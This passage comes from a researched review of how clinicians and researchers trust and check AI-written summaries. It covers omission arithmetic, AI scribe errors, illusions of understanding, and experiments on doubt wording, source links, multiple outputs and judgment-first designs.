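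Researchers could test whether crediting a system with understanding adds to over-reliance, and by how much. They would give clinicians identical drafts with planted omissions, along with the full record, and tell half of them that the system analyses each case in depth and the other half that it fills in a template. If the first group opened the record less often and missed more omissions, that would be evidence that the belief adds to over-reliance, which is currently lacking.

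### The same summary from a colleague and from a machine

Suppose a GP receives two identical summaries of a patient she has never met, one written by a colleague who saw the patient last week and the other generated by a system from a recording of that visit. Most doctors would probably check the machine's summary more closely. Because the text is the same, this may look like just prejudice.

Readers also draw conclusions from what a summary leaves out, and the reliability of those conclusions depends on who or what wrote it. Suppose a GP reads two identical summaries, one written by a colleague and one by a machine, and neither mentions a blood thinner. Suppose also that 200 of every 10,000 patients take one. If colleagues leave the drug out of 5% of the summaries where it applies, 10 of their 9,810 summaries that don't mention it are wrong, or about 0.1%. If the machine leaves it out of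 20%, 40 of its 9,840 are wrong, or about 0.4%. A GP who concludes that the patient isn't taking a blood thinner is therefore about four times as likely to be wrong when relying on the machine's summary.

With other numbers, the comparison would favour the machine. The GP needs reasons to expect one source to leave out more than the other. The obvious candidates are that the colleague was there, can answer for the summary, and makes familiar kinds of mistake.

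A colleague who was in the room has information that no recording contains. A doctor who watched the patient walk in may have seen a swollen calf that nobody mentioned aloud. If she doesn't mention the calf, that is some evidence that it looked normal, whereas its absence from a software scribe's note means only that the subject didn't come up or that the software left it out. But a doctor in the room may not have been paying attention, and a colleague who worked only from the chart doesn't have this advantage.

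It also helps that a person can answer for a summary. The GP can ring her colleague and ask why the summary does not mention the calf, and the colleague can remember, admit a mistake and take more care next time. A model will also produce an answer if asked, but Guinzburg's exchange shows that the answer may be unrelated to what the system did. This is a reason to make a person responsible for the note, though the note will be more accurate only if that person checks it.

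Readers use familiar patterns of error to decide where to look for mistakes. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe an AI scribe used at their Amsterdam hospital. It turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. No human scribe would make either mistake, because anyone taking notes in a heart clinic expects to hear drug names.

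A doctor who reads the line can easily spot "plant care". It is more worrying that doctors developed their reading habits around human mistakes. Meijer and de Jong say that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that they found this unsafe with machine-written drafts. One draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described past cancer treatment. A cardiologist scanning for a junior's typical slips might not look for advice from another specialty.

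Their account is a short report from one department with no error counts, so it cannot show that the scribe made more mistakes than junior doctors do. It does show why trusting a junior colleague's notes is not in itself a reason to trust software whose notes look similar. Doctors can learn the new patterns of error, but an update to the product may change them again.

### Whether a record of reliability is enough

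On an opposing view, the GP doesn't need to consider whether the system understands. She should ask how often it has been right and check its output accordingly. Doctors already act on potassium results from laboratory analysers, which understand nothing, because laboratories test the analysers against samples with known values. Doctors also trust colleagues largely on their track records, since nobody can inspect a colleague's understanding directly.

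In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is adequate, and that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike. By that standard, an AI scribe that reliably records what a patient said about her tablets understands enough for the job.

The blood-thinner example supports this view because its calculation used only error rates. If tests showed that the system left out the drug in 2% of relevant cases, the GP should worry more when her colleague doesn't mention the drug than when the system's output omits it. Presence and familiar errors matter mainly as clues to these rates, and they are less useful than a good measurement.

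A track record only supports trust in cases like those it covers. A potassium test does one narrow thing, while a summary can go wrong in a new way with each patient. An AI scribe with excellent results in routine heart check-ups may do badly when a daughter interprets for her father. A GP can extend her trust in a human colleague to unusual cases by assuming that someone who understands what a blood thinner does will mention it there too. She has less reason to assume this of a model, even if it turns out to be true.

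So a record of measured reliability could be enough if it covered the current version of the product, similar patients, and both omitted and invented details. Few buyers have such a record, given how much Fox and colleagues' error rate depended on the reviewer's standard. Until they do, the GP has good reason to check the machine's summary more closely than her colleague's.

### Illusions of understanding in research

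Even when output is reliable, readers can be wrong about how much they themselves understand. The anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett centre their argument about AI in science on this problem. They warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less", though they do not oppose all use of AI.

Messeri and Crockett argue that people rely on experts they trust because nobody can know everything. They say scientists now rely on AI in a similar way, partly because they expect it to be faster and more objective than people. But people easily mistake knowledge they have access to for knowledge they possess. In one experiment they cite, participants who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked.

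They describe three illusions, which could all arise in the imaginary study of people who skip insulin:

- **Explanatory depth:** the researcher reads the model's theme "treatment as something to hide" and thinks she knows why people hide their injections, but could not explain it.
- **Exploratory breadth:** she studies only questions that a model can answer by sorting passages, and comes to think that these are all the questions worth asking.
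- **Objectivity:** she treats the model's codes as free of any standpoint, although they reflect the text it learned from and the choices of its developers.

As many teams adopt the same tools, Messeri and Crockett expect "monocultures", in which one set of methods and viewpoints displaces others. Such a science would be efficient, but the same weakness could affect all of it. They say that better models will not solve this, and that more convincing ones may make it worse.

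The evidence is strongest for the first illusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people rated how well they understood everyday objects such as zips, then lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a similar effect with language models. An ordinary chatbot gave people a strong sense of understanding but led to the lowest measured learning of the designs tested. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also felt that suggestions improved their understanding, but they did no better when tested.

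These studies mostly involved students or paid online participants. Messeri and Crockett say it is an open question whether expertise protects people, and an experienced qualitative researcher may well recognize a thin theme. Their claims about monocultures are predictions about whole fields, which experiments like these cannot test.

More hopeful writers think AI can improve understanding. Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, describe how computers could lead people to new insights, and imagine machines that come to understand something themselves. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, denies that any current or near-future system has the practical understanding the paper describes, but argues that researchers can gain more of it when AI improves their skills. Eleftheriou and colleagues' results give this some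 support. People who received guided hints from a model learned the most, and those who had to explain the material to their future selves judged their understanding most accurately.

A broader objection is that such illusions are normal and science copes with them. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists often overestimate what they understand, and that easy access to AI will make this worse. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* replies that Shiffrin and colleagues mistake the limits of individuals for failures of the whole system. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that explanations are always incomplete, and that researchers can expose illusions by registering their predictions in advance and building formal models.

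This objection also somewhat weakens Messeri and Crockett's argument. A doctor does not need to understand how a laboratory analyser works, as long as somebody does. But in the insulin study, if a model codes all forty interviews and the researcher reads only the themes, she cannot rely on a colleague's understanding of the participants, because no colleague has read the transcripts either. Cruz makes a related point about calculators, which are safe to rely on partly because anyone can look up the rules of arithmetic.

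A study can also go wrong without a deluded researcher. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that an institution may accept a complete-looking text as an interpretation even if everyone involved knows that a model merely predicted it. A journal that receives well-organised themes and a high agreement score may be unable to tell whether anyone worked out the themes. Conversely, an overconfident researcher does less harm if she marks the model's themes as provisional and keeps the counterexamples.

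Some teams already try to work this way. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a mathematical paper written largely by AI, cites Messeri and Crockett's warning and reports that its authors inspected the theorem statements, experimental logs and claims of novelty by hand. They also told the system to weaken or remove claims that rested on incomplete evidence. A qualitative researcher could adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure into a check that takes less work. Before accepting "treatment as something to hide", she could close the program and write down who hides what from whom, and why, with the passages that support it. If she can't, she should go back to the transcripts.

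## How wording, layout and source links affect trust and error detection

A hospital can choose how a summary looks on the screen, though it can do little about how much its doctors think a model understands. It can show the text alone or add source links, a warning or a confidence rating. Any of these choices may change how much readers trust the text, how many of its errors they find, or both. Researchers have to measure the two effects separately, because a feature can make readers more confident without helping them find more errors. A good feature helps readers reject more wrong statements without making them reject many more correct ones.

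Most experiments on the subject showed paid online participants single answers to factual questions. The results help in choosing which features to try in a clinic, but they don't reliably predict how large the effects would be there.

### Fluency and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old models. In one experiment, participants saw an answer with a long explanation, a short explanation, or just a phrase such as "I am sure".

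People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

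Something similar may happen with summaries. When Ahmad and colleagues had a model rate their summaries for cancer patients, longer ones tended to score higher for usefulness but not for factual correctness. Working clinicians may like long summaries less than the model did. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot of AI chart summaries, found that wordiness and repetition limited the tool's usefulness, but also that 45% of the summaries lacked thoroughness.

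### When clinicians trust the human version more

Polished machine prose does not always win people over. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians trusted machine-written summaries less than those written by doctors. The researchers took 292 discharges from one week in April 2025 at a Dutch academic hospital and had a tool built on GPT-4o write a second summary of each. Two clinicians from a panel of eight then rated each pair without knowing which summary was which.

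Both reviewers trusted the physicians' summaries in 95.5% of cases and the machine's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the machine's summaries and none of the physicians'. But the median total quality score was 14 out of 15 for both types of summary. The machine's summaries were more concise, less complete and about equally correct.

Mehri and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have recognised the machine's style and rated its writing lower. This is plausible, because reviewers in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) took an absence of mistakes as a sign that AI had written a text, and expected grammatical errors and missing words from people. Polished writing may therefore make some readers suspicious.

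Missing content is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The machine-written summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians', and 20 of them scored two or lower out of five for completeness. Half of those 20 left out the clinical course, which a discharge summary is mainly meant to record, so a doctor would be right not to rely on them.

The ratings are of little use for judging error detection, because the reviewers could not see the patients' records. They could notice that a summary had no treatment plan, but not that it gave the wrong dose. They reported no hallucinations, which is only weak evidence that there were none.

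An explicit AI label seems to have little effect either way, judging by the experiments with suggested codes and with incorrect medical advice. It gives readers a reason to check the text but doesn't show them where the errors might be. Filling in the model's codes in advance increased annotators' agreement with the model more than a label did.

### Words of doubt

Phrases of uncertainty help people reject wrong answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, some answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".

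People who saw AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no expressions of doubt. They also answered correctly more often (72.8% versus 63.9%). Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but", had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

| Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
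|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Expressing doubt in the first person reduced the harm from the system's wrong answers by a little under half. It barely changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, but it made them less willing to use it. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to leave out such expressions of doubt.

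Small changes in wording, such as "fairly sure" instead of "pretty sure", can affect reliance more than most writers would expect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

Expressions of doubt also need to accompany the answers that are likely to be wrong. In the Copilot experiment, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when an impersonal phrase of doubt preceded a right answer. Steyvers and colleagues tried to match the wording to the model's internal probability, so that answers expressed doubt only when that probability was low. People's estimates moved closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers simulated this by selecting the ratings where wording and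 probability happened to match, and people's own answers did not become more accurate.

A clinical summary can contain doubt about the diagnosis and doubt about the transcription. A doctor may have written "possible gout", and the summary has to keep the word "possible". The software may also fail to distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" in the patient's speech. If the summary marks both kinds of doubt with "possibly", the reader cannot tell whether to order a test or listen to the recording.

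It would be clearer to leave the doctor's doubt in the text and highlight the software's uncertainty, but the evidence on highlighting is mixed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that some kinds of uncertainty information have helped people rely on models appropriately and others have not. The most encouraging result with doctors comes from the trial in which they did better when they saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy. Highlighting could also lead readers to assume that unmarked text is safe, and software cannot highlight a missing sentence.

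### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues' experiment separates trust from error detection better than most experiments do. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

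| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

(Without any extras, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

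Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But sources also made people more confident after a wrong answer, by about as much as explanations did, so a survey of users' confidence would not have shown that sources worked better.

When the model's answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit. Showing both also produced the most agreement with right answers, so it might still give the best overall results in a hospital where the model is nearly always right.

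Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with figures of about 213 million people out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways, but a contradiction is probably still a useful clue to an error. A summary can easily remove that clue, so if two notes give different doses, the summary should include both.

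### How a source link works in a chart summary

A source link connects a statement in the summary to a passage in the record. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a version that works sentence by sentence:

1. The software splits the clinical notes into sentences.
2. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
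3. It compares each sentence in the summary with every sentence in the note it came from, and picks the closest match.
4. When the clinician clicks on the summary sentence, the note opens beside it, scrolled to the match, with the match highlighted.

Source links save the clinician from searching a long note for one line. But the software matches text by similarity, so a linked line may not support the statement. It might well link "takes ramipril" to "stopped ramipril in March", because both mention the same blood-pressure drug. A doctor who opens that link will see the mistake at once. However, the software classes any match with a similarity score of at least 0.70 as "verified", and a doctor who relied on that category could be badly misled.

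Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 clinicians and medical students tested the source links on invented charts and rated the links' usability at 86 out of 100 on average. The tests did not measure whether the links helped them find more errors.

The best evidence on whether source links help readers catch errors comes from a small study of patients. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) linked phrases in GPT-4's summaries to the original medical notes, which were about 300 words long. They chose summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors, and asked 20 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, questions that depended on noticing those errors. With links, participants answered 70% of the questions correctly and took 1.8 minutes per question, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without links.

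Participants' confidence was about the same with and without links, so in this study the links improved error detection without affecting trust. The size of the effect is partly due to the study's design, because the questions directed participants to the faulty passages, which doesn't happen when a doctor reads a real summary.

Source links can also be wrong. Experts who checked 159 links found 12 incorrect and another 18 slightly off in meaning. They took 10 to 25 minutes to check each summary and its links, which is far too long for a clinic.

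Links let readers quickly check the facts in a summary, but not find facts that the summary leaves out. Kambhamettu and colleagues' design partly addresses this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every passage of the note that the summary covers, which leaves the omitted passages unhighlighted. This could work well for a 300-word note, but in a chart with hundreds of notes, nearly everything would be unhighlighted.

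### Whether readers open the links

People mostly don't check the citations in machine-written answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated how far they trusted its answers. Some answers had one citation and some had five, and for some participants the software picked the citations at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and merely hovering the mouse over a number to see a web address counted as a check.

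Citations raised people's trust in answers, and one citation raised it as much as five did. Random citations also raised trust, although less than relevant ones. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked, perhaps because they already doubted those answers.

Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Since sources raised average confidence so much, a link evidently reassures people who have not opened it. It is less clear whether this reassurance does harm. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they left the sources unopened, and 19.5% if the answer came without sources. So there is no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers. But participants chose whether to click, and all the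 sources were real and mostly accurate.

Clinicians also open source links selectively. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians who had to summarise complex cases opened an average of 2.9 links per chart review, with averages for individual cases ranging from 0.9 to 5.8. If one of 30 linked statements in a summary is wrong, a doctor who opens three links at random has a 10% chance of opening the one for that statement.

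Participants in Parambath and colleagues' study wanted to check statements that were important or unexpected. This approach is sensible and should catch a bizarre diagnosis, but it is less likely to catch a common drug listed at its usual dose when the patient no longer takes it.

### Several outputs side by side

A model can produce different answers to the same question, but most products show only one. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reports a study in which 19 people, nearly all graduate students, saw either one answer from GPT-4 or ten at once. The number of answers had no significant effect on their ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

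In interviews, some participants said they became more careful when the model's answers differed, and one concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Others took the variety as a sign of wide knowledge. When the answers agreed, some treated this as proof that they were correct, and one said they would not even check Google.

The majority answer can be wrong. One of the study's questions was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers opened by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family.

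Several versions of a summary might be most useful for finding omissions. If two of three summaries of the same chart mention a penicillin allergy, the reader has a reason to check the chart. If all three leave it out, the reader may feel surer that the patient has no such allergy. Reading three summaries also takes about three times as long as reading one.

### Designs that ask for a judgment first

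Another approach is to add a step, called a cognitive forcing function, that makes people think before the output can influence them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of these steps with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds.

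When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient despite the AI's mistake rose from 8% to 27% with these designs, but was 49% among people who had no AI. The three designs did about equally well. A simpler alternative, showing the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low, was not significantly better than an explanation alone.

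Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% without the forcing designs and 57% with them. With the forcing designs, people caught more of the AI's mistakes but apparently also rejected more of its good suggestions. This trade-off might suit a hospital where a missed error can be fatal, but not one where the main problem is delay.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so user approval is a bad way to choose between designs. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, and the benefit for everyone else was small and uncertain.

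The 2026 trial *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* suggests that forming a diagnosis before seeing AI suggestions can help clinicians keep correct answers. Clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases, and those in the AI group could revise their answers after seeing a model's suggestions. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. The AI group included the correct diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the AI group probably also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

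A GP who has just seen a patient could jot down the three most important facts before the draft summary appears. Writing a whole summary first would defeat the purpose of the tool. If she writes "stopped ramipril" and the draft lists ramipril as current, she will probably notice. She will also notice if the draft omits the drug, which no source link could reveal. At 30 seconds each, these notes would take eight minutes over 16 visits, half the time a scribe saved in the largest study.

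Even a doctor who has never met the patient can decide what she needs to know, such as allergies and blood thinners, before she opens the summary. Similarly, a qualitative researcher can code a few transcripts before seeing the model's codes.

### One faulty summary in three forms

Suppose the woman with the painful knee moves house, and her new GP receives this summary of her record: "She has gout in her right knee. At a telephone appointment in May, examination showed no swelling of the calf. Her blood pressure is well controlled on ramipril 5 mg daily."

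The summary contains three false statements and leaves out two important facts. The GP could see it as plain prose, as prose with a source link on each statement, or as a checklist without links, with rows for diagnosis, examination findings, medicines and allergies.

| Error | Polished prose | Prose with links | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists ramipril as current, though she stopped it in March | Hidden | Visible if the GP opens the link | Hidden |
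| Gives gout as definite, though her doctor wrote "possible gout" | Hidden | Visible if the GP opens the link | Hidden |
| Reports an examination by telephone | Visible to a careful reader | Visible, and the software finds no source to link | Harder to see |
| Leaves out a penicillin allergy | Hidden | Hidden | Visible as an empty row |
| Leaves out her sister's blood clot | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

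In the prose, readers can detect only the impossible examination, because "telephone" and "examination" are in the same sentence. The checklist removes even that clue by listing "no calf swelling" under examination findings without mentioning the telephone. But it is the only form that shows the allergy is missing, because the row for it is visibly empty. It can show only the omissions its designer expected. It has no row for family history, so nothing marks the sister's clot as missing.

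A checklist with links would expose four of the five errors if the GP opened the links. A row for family history would catch the fifth, but adding a row for everything would make the checklist as long as the chart. The software must also mark empty rows as "not found". If it writes "no known allergies" in an empty row, it turns an omission into a fabrication, and the GP may prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

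In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) built a summary tool that resembles a checklist with links. Specialists listed the facts that matter in heart failure, a model looked for each one in the patient's notes, and a second step turned the findings into a summary with fixed headings and references at the end. Eight physicians then answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, half the time with the chart alone and half the time with both the chart and the summary.

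When the physicians had the summary, they used it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy was about the same with the summary (86.7%) as without it (88.1%). They saved less than a minute per patient, which could be due to chance. They valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them, and asked for sources to appear when they hovered over a statement.

The physicians were most cautious about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, the group of drugs that includes ramipril. They relied on the summary alone for 27.6% of those questions, compared with 82.7% of questions about heart procedures. The researchers did not plant errors or test an ordinary prose summary, so it is still unknown whether the fixed headings would have helped the physicians notice a missing fact.
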